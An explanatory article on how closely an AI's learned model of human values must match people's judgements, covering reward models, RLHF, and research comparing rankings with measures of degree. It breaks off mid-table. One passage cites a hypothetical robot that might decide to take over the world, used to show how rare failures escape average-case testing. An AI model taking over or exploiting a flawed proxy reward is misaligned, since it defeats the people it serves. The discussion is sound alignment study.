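# How precisely an AI must agree with human value judgements

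## What it means for an AI to agree with a human value judgement

Value learning means building a model of what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down. There is no formula for a helpful answer or a neatly folded towel, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one, and a machine-learning system can fit a model to thousands of these choices. The best-known form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released.

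An AI's model of what people value is never perfect, and researchers disagree about how accurate it has to be. It may be enough for the AI to call the same things good and bad as people do, or to rank outcomes in the same order. If it might also need to match how much better people judge one outcome to be than another, someone has to decide how large an error is tolerable.

The field has no settled vocabulary for this question. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Here, a person's *true values* are the values the system ought to capture, and the *learned values* are the system's model of them. For argument's sake, we assume that the true values assign a number to every outcome.

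### From choices to a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that get high scores. Developers can also leave the language model as it is and use the reward model to pick the best of several answers.

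The middle step is difficult because people's choices don't always match their preferences, such as when they misread something, get tired, lack information or give in to temptation. Preference inference means reasoning back from choices to the preferences behind them, and it always relies on some assumption about how people go wrong. One simple assumption is that people value most what they choose most often. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) compared computer models with the judgements of human subjects who saw an agent's choices, and found that the subjects did not infer the agent's preferences this way.

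How much human mistakes matter depends on the ambition of the project. A system that only imitates people can copy their mistakes and still match human performance. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger aim: modelling what humans care about well enough for an AI to act on it better than humans could. A system with that aim has to separate people's mistakes from their values.

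Reward models usually handle mistakes with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. If the first option has score *s* and the second has score *t*, the probability that the person picks the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s))

where e is about 2.718. Take scores of 5 and 4. The gap is 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), and the person picks the higher-scored option about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give an even split, and a wide gap gives near-certainty. Training runs the formula in reverse, searching for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable.

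The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, so scores of 105 and 104 would fit the choices as well as 5 and 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of utility. It also treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process and does not claim that human values really are single numbers.

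### Four standards of agreement

Suppose a person values three outcomes, C, B and A, at 0, 80 and 100. Her threshold for an acceptable outcome is 10, so she would accept B or A and refuse C. One learned model values the outcomes at 0, 20 and 100, and another values them at 1, 79 and 101. Whether either model agrees with her depends on the standard of agreement.

The weakest standard is **verdict agreement**, which requires the AI and the person to call the same things good or bad, allowed or forbidden. Measured from her line, the true values are −10, 70 and 90, and any change that keeps their signs preserves this agreement. Both learned models meet the standard, as would a model that swapped the values of A and B, since it would still accept both and refuse C.

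**Ordering agreement** requires the AI to rank outcomes as the person does, whatever the gaps between them. Any change that keeps the order is harmless, even if it widens some gaps and narrows others. Numbers that convey only this order form an *ordinal* scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the classification of scales still in use. His classic example of an ordinal scale was the hardness of minerals, and he noted that most scales widely used by psychologists were also ordinal (Stevens, 1946, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*). Both learned models also meet the requirement for ordering agreement, because both rank A above B and B above C.

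A **match in degree** also requires the gaps between outcomes to be in the same proportions for the AI as for the person. This takes a *cardinal* scale, which Stevens calls an *interval* scale. Temperature is the standard example. If outcomes A, B and C are at 100, 80 and 0 on the Centigrade scale, they are at 212, 176 and 32 on the Fahrenheit scale. The two sets of numbers agree exactly in degree because B is four-fifths of the way from C to A on both. The only changes that preserve this agreement are multiplying every value by the same positive number, which changes the unit, and adding the same constant to every value, which changes the zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains how to find such numbers for a person's preferences, usually from her choices between gambles.

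By this measure, neither learned model matches exactly. The first places B 20 per cent of the way from C to A, and the second places it 78 per cent of the way, when the true figure is 80 per cent. The second error is much smaller, and the standard of an **approximate match in degree** takes account of this. It allows a change of zero and unit, and then an error up to a stated limit. The model with scores of 1, 79 and 101 is off by one point at each outcome, so it passes at a tolerance of one point. The model with scores of 0, 20 and 100 is off by 60 points at B. Even the best change of zero and unit, adding 30 to every score, leaves it off by 30 points at all three outcomes.

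| Standard | Changes to the numbers that do no harm | Learned values 0, 20, 100 | Learned values 1, 79, 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict agreement | Any that keep the signs, measured from the person's line | Passes | Passes |
| Ordering agreement | Any that keep the order | Passes | Passes |
| Approximate match in degree (within 1 point) | A change of zero and unit, plus an error of up to 1 point | Fails | Passes |
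| Exact match in degree | Only a change of zero and unit | Fails | Fails |

The four standards run from weakest to strongest, with two complications. First, adding 50 to every value in the first learned model while leaving the line at 10 preserves the order but makes the model accept C. Ordering agreement, and even an exact match in degree, therefore guarantees the right verdicts only if the line moves with the values. The easiest way to ensure this is to include a borderline outcome among the things the person ranks. Second, an error of up to one point in each value can reverse the order of two outcomes less than two points apart, or push an outcome across the line if it was within a point of it.

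Two people can have all the same preferences, including those about gambles, even if one loves the option they both rank first and the other thinks it is only the least bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, neither ordinal nor cardinal utilities based on such preferences allow comparisons between people. An AI that matched each person's preferences perfectly would therefore not settle how to weigh one person against the other.

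### What comparisons reveal about degree

A developer who wants a match in degree needs data that contain information about degree. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which kinds of data do. It identifies which sets of values each source of human data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity, and which differences between values have no effect on the result of each use. The data are good enough for a use if the differences they cannot resolve have no effect on its result. This framing is helpful because it ties the precision a system needs to the job it has to do.

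Suppose the person in the example never makes a mistake, so she picks A over B, B over C and A over C every time. Those choices fit the false values of 0, 20 and 100 for C, B and A as well as they fit the true values of 0, 80 and 100. Asking her a million more times would not help, because error-free comparisons of outcomes reveal only the order of her values, not how far apart they are.

Now suppose that she makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes. Dividing her values by 20, for convenience, puts C, B and A at 0, 4 and 5. With these values, she picks A over B about 73 per cent of the time and B over C about 98 per cent of the time. The false values, on the same scale, are 0, 1 and 5, which predict 98 per cent for A over B and 73 per cent for B over C. Enough repeated choices would show that the false values are wrong, so a person who makes exactly this kind of mistake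 reveals more about her values than a person who makes none.

Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the mistakes and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) criticise it on both points in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Both choice rates are close to 100 per cent, so the formula gives the two improvements equal weight. Real datasets also typically contain each pair of answers only once, so there is no choice rate to observe.

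The complaint about single comparisons is the less serious of the two, because a reward model pools many similar pairs and may recover something like a choice rate. Pooling does not help with the medical example, where the choice rate itself seems to measure how easy a difference is to spot, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

### Error at every outcome and error on average

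"Within one point" can mean that the learned value is within one point of the true value at every outcome, which is a bound on the *pointwise* error. It can also mean that the errors average one point or less over some collection of outcomes.

A model with a small average error can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose there are 10,000 outcomes, and the best is worth 100. A learned model values every outcome correctly except one, which is worth 0 but which the model scores at 200. The average error is 200 divided by 10,000, or 0.02 points, one-fiftieth of the one-point error of the model with 1, 79 and 101. Yet a system that searches all 10,000 outcomes for the highest score will choose the misjudged one and get 0 instead of 100. The loss of 100 points is its *regret*, the true value lost by acting on the learned values instead of the true ones. If the error is at most one point everywhere,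 regret cannot exceed two points, because the model can overrate the chosen outcome by at most one point and underrate the best outcome by at most one.

Training provides only the weaker kind of assurance. Lambert describes a reward model as minimising a loss averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence about rare outcomes, and weaker still about outcomes unlike any in the data.

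The forum post *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* informally illustrates the same gap with invented numbers. It imagines a robot that has learned to fold towels well but has a one in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the robot has a nearly three in four chance of getting through a year of safety tests without incident, and the expected wait for the disaster is about three years. The fault here is a rare decision, whereas in the earlier example it was a mis-scored outcome, but in both cases a system with a good average record can still cause a disaster.

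A *proxy* is anything a system optimises in place of the true values, whether it comes from data or from a programmer. The general worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it becomes the target of optimisation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's 1975 version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For an AI system, this pressure is *optimisation pressure*, meaning how widely and how hard the system searches for the option that scores highest on its learned values.

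### Where the positions divide

Researchers have defended very different standards of agreement. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, holds that a reward model only has to preserve the correct ranking. Whitfill and Slocum reply, in effect, that a developer who only has a ranking of answers to each request cannot decide whether to fix a dangerous error in the answer to one request or polish the style of the answer to another.

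Those who think the degree of agreement matters disagree about how much error is acceptable. *What is ambitious value learning?* starts from the view that even small errors in specifying a goal can lead to bad results, though a reply in its comments says that a "sufficiently close" set of learned values might still bring about a great future. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a concern that present methods may not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a very powerful AI safely. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) is less strict, arguing that researchers should not aim for an ideal inference of what people desire.

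Much of this disagreement is about three questions. The first is how hard the system optimises, and whether people can correct its errors once they appear. The second is how definite human judgements are. If a person cannot say whether B is worth 60 or 80, a model has no more exact value to match. The third is the empirical question of how closely the learned values of current models agree with people's judgements in tests.

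## The case that the right verdicts and rankings are enough

The case for qualitative agreement is that if a system uses its learned values only to choose between options, how much better it rates one option than another never affects what it does. A developer who works to get those differences right is then wasting effort.

### Choosing uses only the order

If a person values outcomes A, B and C at 100, 80 and 0, and a learned model assigns them 100, 20 and 0, the model is badly wrong about B. Yet a system that uses the model and can bring about any of the three will choose A, or B if A is unavailable, just as she would. The same holds for any set of known outcomes and any change to the numbers that preserves their order. The outcome with the highest true value still has the highest learned value, so the system chooses it and regret is zero.

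An approximate match in degree guarantees slightly less than a correct ranking does, because an error within the permitted margin can reverse the order of two outcomes that are close in value. Choosing the worse outcome would then cause only a tiny loss, but a correct ranking would have avoided it.

The same reasoning applies when developers leave a language model unchanged and use a reward model to pick the best of *n* answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for this purpose, for any language model and any *n*. Such a reward model always picks the truly best answer in a batch, and no reward model can do better than that. The answer it picks from 10,000 is on average at least as good as the one it picks from ten, so searching harder doesn't cause the decline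 in quality associated with Goodhart's law.

The argument requires a model to rank correctly every pair of outcomes that the search can reach. This is a much stronger condition than high average accuracy, which is what developers usually report for a reward model. In the earlier example of 10,000 outcomes, the model with a single error misranks at most 9,999 of about 50 million pairs, so its ranking is at least 99.98 per cent accurate. A system that uses it to search all the outcomes still loses 100 points.

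Filters and prohibitions need less than a ranking. A filter that blocks dangerous answers only has to put each answer on the right side of a line, and how far a blocked answer falls short makes no difference. But verdicts don't help to choose among the options that pass. If the line is at 10, a system that has only the person's verdicts could pick an outcome worth 10 when one worth 100 is available. Verdict agreement therefore suits a system whose task is to stay within limits, or one that has some other way to choose among the options that pass.

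### Why preference training asks for comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the system a numerical reward at each step, and the system learns to maximise the total. Christiano, Leike and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In their setting, a human overseer compares two segments of the system's behaviour and says which is better. If the overseer's choices are based on a known reward function, a researcher can check the trained system against it. Otherwise, they write, one can only evaluate qualitatively how well the system satisfies the overseer's preferences.

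Comparisons are attractive as data because a rater can make them without inventing a scale, keeping it steady or using the same one as other raters. She might score a summary 70 out of 100 today and 60 tomorrow without changing her mind about which of two summaries is better.

The two answers in a comparison usually respond to the same request. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that, in such comparisons, a developer can add a different constant to the scores for each request without changing any of the choices that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Such data therefore can't show whether a good answer to one request should outscore a good answer to another. A system picking an answer doesn't need that information, because all its candidates respond to the same request.

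Sun turns the practice into a principle called *order consistency*, which is ordering agreement applied to answers. Sun argues by comparison with neural networks that sort images or documents, which are often overconfident but which people use anyway because they sort accurately. On this view, using the Bradley-Terry model makes the job harder than necessary, because it means predicting how often people will choose each answer as well as which answer is better.

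Sun's alternative is a classifier that takes one answer at a time, predicts whether it won its comparison, and uses the strength of that prediction as a score. The theory assumes only that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap between two answers is wider. Their mistakes don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun proves that, under this assumption, a model that agrees closely enough with the raters' choices will also agree with the true order on most pairs.

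The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model stood in for the human raters, and Sun measured success by the quality of the answer that each trained reward model picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

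These results are good evidence that a developer can give up the Bradley-Terry formula and still get a useful ranking. But picking the best of 500 answers uses only the ranking, so the test could not have detected any harm from distorted gaps.

Sun also tried comparing answers to different requests, and the resulting reward models picked better answers. The gain was largest when the two answers to a single request were very similar. Answers to different requests tend to be further apart in value, which makes the better one easier to identify. Such comparisons also extend the ranking across requests, which addresses a small part of Whitfill and Slocum's complaint about the developer who must choose between fixing a dangerous error and polishing a style. She would know that the dangerous answer was the worse of the two, but not which repair was the bigger improvement.

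### Changes that leave the best policy alone

So far the system has made only one choice. A robot or software agent makes many, so it needs a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here too, many different sets of reward values lead to the same behaviour, and researchers have worked out which ones.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger and earns 10 points for reaching it. A programmer adds one point for every step towards the charger, so walking straight there now earns 15 points. But the robot could earn 20 points by stepping forward and back 20 times, without ever reaching the charger. Subtracting a point for every step away fixes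 this. Stepping forward and back then earns nothing, every route to the charger earns the same bonus of 5, and the best route is the same as it was without the bonuses.

The general rule is to give each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to add to the reward for each step

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In the robot's case, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the charger. The additions cancel out along any route except for the potentials at its two ends, so they cannot make one route from the same start to the same finish look better than another. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from these additions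 and multiplication by a positive number, any change to the rewards may produce a worse policy, unless one knows something further about the environment.

Skalse and colleagues show that many more changes to the rewards are harmless when one knows the environment. A change is harmless if, in every situation, the same actions remain best once later rewards are counted. The rewards for inferior actions can be almost anything, provided those actions stay inferior.

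This freedom disappears when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two situations with equal chance, and the true reward is 5 either way. A learned reward of 105 for the first and −95 for the second has the same average, so it recommends the same behaviour. If the system moves to an environment where the first situation occurs 90 per cent of the time, the true average is still 5 but the learned average is 85. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a learned reward differs from the true one in this way, even small differences between two environments can remove every guarantee. They also point out that practical training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one.

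The example discredits a weaker standard than ordering agreement, on which a model is good enough if it happens to recommend the right behaviour in one setting. It does less damage to ordering agreement itself. The person is indifferent between the two situations, but the learned rewards put them 200 points apart, so the model fails to rank them as she does.

### When rewards add up over steps

Ordering agreement has a more serious problem with sequences of steps. Suppose a person values the two steps of one course of action at 5 and 5, and the two steps of another at 9 and 0. The first course is better, by 10 to 9. A system that squares every reward ranks the single steps as the person does, since 0, 5 and 9 become 0, 25 and 81. But the totals become 50 and 81, so the system chooses the worse course.

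The defender of rankings can reply that the person should have ranked whole courses of action. The squared rewards put these two courses in the wrong order, so they fail the standard, and a single comparison is enough to show this. Existing practice partly does this already. Christiano and colleagues had people compare segments of behaviour, and people who rate language models normally compare complete answers, not individual words.

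*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that comparisons of single states can be easier to collect than comparisons of longer stretches, since a rater of a video game can look at one frame instead of watching a full video. The paper's method accepts both kinds. The number of possible courses of action also grows quickly with the number of steps. Twenty steps with two options at each give more than a million courses, too many for people to rank. In practice, a system learns rewards for single steps whose totals reproduce the rankings people gave.

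At that point the defender is relying on degrees of value again. Preferring a course with steps worth 5 and 5 to one with steps worth 9 and 0 implies that the gap between 5 and 0 is larger than the gap between 9 and 5. A ranking of courses thus contains information about how far apart the steps are in value. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, error-free rankings of courses and of parts of courses determine the reward for every possible step, apart from the choice of unit. In others, the rankings leave more undetermined, but the possible rewards still differ only by changes that preserve order and keep zero at zero.

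So the reply succeeds, but it narrows the disagreement. People need only give rankings, but a system that adds up rewards can need to come close to matching how much people value each step in order to rank whole courses of action correctly. The reply also depends on the system knowing where each course leads. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free rankings are not sufficient when chance plays a part.

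### When the scores train a language model

Picking the best of *n* answers leaves the language model unchanged. The standard method instead uses the scores to train the model, and then the gaps between scores matter in two ways.

The first comes from what the training aims at. Developers train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour, which helps to preserve the abilities it already had. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, the trained model gives the better answer about 73 per cent of the time when their scores differ by 1, and about 98 per cent of the time when they differ by 4. Two reward models can therefore agree on every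 ranking and still produce different language models. Correctly ordered scores guarantee some improvement, because training moves probability from worse answers to better ones, but the size of the improvement depends on the gaps between the scores.

The second concerns speed, the subject of the paper by Razin and colleagues. During training, the language model writes answers, and each becomes more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the average. If the scores barely differ, the model has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the model. They prove that the time needed to reach a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold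 raises the bound tenfold.

Training a language model with a reward model can therefore be very slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training can also be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else. The proof of this second result uses a simplified language model in which each answer has its own adjustable number.

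To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model that is small by current standards. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true values. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, varying the share of training requests whose answers came from Pythia itself. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's own scores by 1,000 on half of the requests, which left the ranking of answers to each request perfect but greatly reduced the spread of the scores. They put all the models on a common overall scale before comparing them.

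| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of Pythia's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, reduced spread | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (the "true values") | 0.256 | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking and reduced spread raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and 0.94 for a measure that averaged variance with accuracy. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. They acknowledge that accuracy does not always correlate negatively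 with progress.

A defender of rankings can reply that a reward model with the right ranking still pushes training in the right direction, even if slowly. The inaccurate models' advantage also did not last. With enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. High variance does not make up for inaccuracy either. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

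The defender might also propose stretching the scores, since changes that preserve their order are supposed to do no harm. The simplest way, multiplying every score by a constant, does not seem to work. It also multiplies the noise in the training signal, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between answers, but they leave open how best to increase the spread.

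Their results give no more support to people who want a match in degree. For each request, the sixth reward model's scores were ArmoRM's scores in a different unit, so the gaps between answers to the same request were in exactly the right proportions. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

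## The case that degrees of value must match

A ranking of outcomes is enough when the outcome of each option is known. Most decisions involve uncertainty, and many require accepting a loss in one case, or for one person, for a gain elsewhere. People who think degrees of value must match argue that the right choice then depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

### Choosing under risk

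Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's computers overnight and could install a new version of some software. If the installation works, the manager gets outcome A, which she values at 100. If it fails, the computers will be down in the morning, which is outcome C, worth 0. Leaving the old version in place is outcome B, worth 80. The installation has an even chance of working, so its expected value is half of 100 plus half of 0, or 50, and she would rather keep the old version.

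A learned model that scores C, B and A at 0, 20 and 100 ranks the outcomes as she does. But an agent using this model installs the software, because 50 is more than 20, and she loses 30 points in expectation.

The same problem arises at other odds. The manager wants the installation only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent, but the agent, following the model, will choose it at anything above 20 per cent, so it chooses wrongly whenever the chance is between the two. If the model put B at 60, the agent would choose correctly at even odds but would still go ahead at a 70 per cent chance of success, which she would refuse. The agent cannot work out which risks are worth taking from knowing only that B lies somewhere between C and A.

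The odds at which a person is indifferent can also serve as a definition of degree. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles (completeness).
- If she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third (transitivity).
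- If she prefers A to B and B to C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
- If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome (independence).

The theorem shows that we can assign numbers to such a person's outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. To find the manager's number for B, we can set C at 0 and A at 100, then ask her what chance of A would make a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. If she answers 80 per cent, B is worth 80.

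A number found this way reflects both how good B is and how she feels about risk. She might put B at 80 because the old software is nearly as good as the new, or because she dreads a failure. The difference hardly matters for an agent acting on her behalf, since it has to take the risks she would take.

A defender of rankings could propose asking people to rank gambles as well as outcomes. That would work, and the theorem starts from only a ranking of gambles. But a model that ranks every gamble as the manager does must also match her values in degree. So although people would need to give only rankings, the system would need more than a ranking of outcomes.

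### Trade-offs between requests

A developer choosing between two language models also faces uncertainty, because she doesn't know what users will ask. Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a plan that gives each possible answer to each possible request some probability. They prove that if a developer's preferences between such plans meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, she chooses as if she scored every answer and added up the scores, each weighted by the answer's probability.

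These scores allow slightly more freedom than an ordinary match in degree. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one request changes nothing, and the constant can differ between requests, but the unit has to be the same for every request. Razin and colleagues' reward model breaks this rule because they shrank its scores on half of the requests, so an improvement on those requests counts for a thousandth of an equal improvement elsewhere.

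Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which two models answer the same three requests. The first model corrects a grave medical error in one answer, an improvement worth 100. The second leaves that error in place but slightly improves the other two answers, by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first model's total improvement is far larger, at 100 compared with 0.4.

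The main theorem is that no algorithm given only which of two answers is better can always select the developer's favourite from the available models. The proof needs two models and two requests, with each model giving the better answer to a different request. Two developers can agree about which answer to each request is better but disagree about which request matters more. Their comparisons produce identical datasets, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons can't help, because the developers agree on every comparison.

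The theorem matters only if the developer can't have both improvements. If training could produce the best answer to every request, a ranking of the answers to each would be enough. To see whether training makes trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The average fit to the choices improved, but the fit got worse on 27 per cent of the comparisons. Training therefore improved the fit on some comparisons at the expense of others, without any data on which mattered more.

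The developer could avoid the theorem by comparing whole models instead of single answers, which amounts to ranking whole gambles. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to decide which of two leading language models she prefers.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that a language model already has a set of strategies for answering, and that further training mostly teaches it when to use each one. Since the model can't distinguish between all requests, some requests have to share a strategy.

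Suppose a model must use one strategy for ten mathematics questions. Answering directly gives nine correct, tidy answers worth 100 each and one wrong answer worth 0. Stopping to check and backtrack gives ten correct but long-winded answers worth 95 each. The direct strategy wins nine of the ten comparisons, but it averages 90 while the careful strategy averages 95. If a rater says only which answer is better, the developer can't tell that the direct strategy's one loss outweighs its nine wins.

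Zhao and colleagues tested part of this account on 50 reasoning and mathematics questions. For each question, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human rater would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the test showed how backtracking makes an answer less likely to be preferred, but excluded questions where backtracking corrects a wrong answer.

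They also prove that, for any starting model and any training algorithm, there are values for which the best attainable model beats the one that training produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free rankings and no disagreement between raters. However, it is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of the loss on ordinary requests.

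### Reading degree from choice rates

One way to avoid these results is to infer how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it, as the Bradley-Terry model does. But once nearly everyone chooses the better answer, that rate can barely rise further, however much more the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum made this point by comparing a spelling error with dangerous medical advice.

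Zhao and colleagues add that a developer would have to know in advance how people's inconsistency relates to the strength of their preferences. Even then, some relationships would not reveal how strong a preference is. For example, if people choose each answer in proportion to its value, they will pick an answer worth 90 over one worth 30 three times out of four. They will pick an answer worth 3 over one worth 1 just as often, although the gap in value is 2 instead of 60.

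*MixDPO* (2026) points out that current methods also tend to apply one fixed sensitivity to every training example, which amounts to assuming that all raters are equally decisive about all requests.

### Measuring degree in money

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the size of an improvement in money, by asking raters for the most they would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. Ratings from one to five won't do, because nothing ensures that a five is worth five times as much as a one. They then train a model to minimize the squared error between the gaps in its scores and the amounts raters gave. They prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions about money, this procedure always selects the developer's preferred model.

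Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from two public datasets. Some judgements expressed value in units of a reference improvement instead of money. The raters reported informally that naming a sum made each comparison take about 6 to 10 per cent longer. In one highly valued case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a case with a low value, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and one was slightly more formal. A small check found agreement between raters of about 67 per cent.

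Whitfill and Slocum report that training on the sums cut the squared error in predicting held-out sums by 55.92 per cent, compared with ordinary DPO on the choices alone. Some of this gain was expected, because only the first method was trained to minimise this error. They also argue that the sums count against the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve they say the model implies. This argument is weak, because the model describes how often people would choose between the same two answers and does not restrict how gaps vary from one pair of answers to another.

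Three experiments tested whether training on the sums leads to better models. In the simplest, the raters judged three requests one at a time and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those requests. Here, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more of the three comparisons, while training on the sums favours the model with the larger total. Training on the sums led to the preferred model in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.29 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the sums led to the preferred model 91.67 per cent of the time, against 33.33 per cent for DPO.

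The next experiment used a language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a reward model in place of human raters. Training on the exact gaps between the reward model's scores produced answers that the reward model scored 50 per cent higher on average than those from DPO. This method was further ahead after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after 14,000. The advantage came mainly from pairs of answers with medium or large gaps. People can't report gaps this precisely, so the result shows what measurements of degree could achieve under ideal conditions.

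The last experiment trained the same language model on the human sums.

| Measure | DPO on choices | Training on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
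| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods agreed with the raters about equally often, but training on the sums did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning.

These gains are modest, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. When they varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, the advantage on the measure weighted by the sums stayed positive but ranged from about 4 to 28 points.

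The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 to a rater is worth exactly as much as five $1 improvements. The raters only stated what they would pay, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and actual payments are not very different. Whether willingness to pay reliably measures degrees of value is a separate question.

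### Trade-offs between people

So far the target has been one person's values, such as the developer's preference in Whitfill and Slocum. Most developers, however, pool comparisons from many people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to those who need the money.

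Three students are enough to show the problem. Assume for now that their values are on a common scale from 0 to 100. One student needs a grant and values an answer about grants at 100 and an answer about essays at 0. The other two value the grant answer at 0 and the essay answer at 23. If nobody makes a mistake, the essay answer wins two votes to one, although the grant answer has the higher total value, 100 to 46.

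Mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula help, but not enough. Suppose a student picks the better answer 99 per cent of the time when the gap is 100 points, the widest possible. Under the same formula, the student would pick the better answer 74 per cent of the time when the gap is 23 points.

| | Value of grant answer | Value of essay answer | Chance of picking grant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
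| Student who needs a grant | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 23 | 26% |
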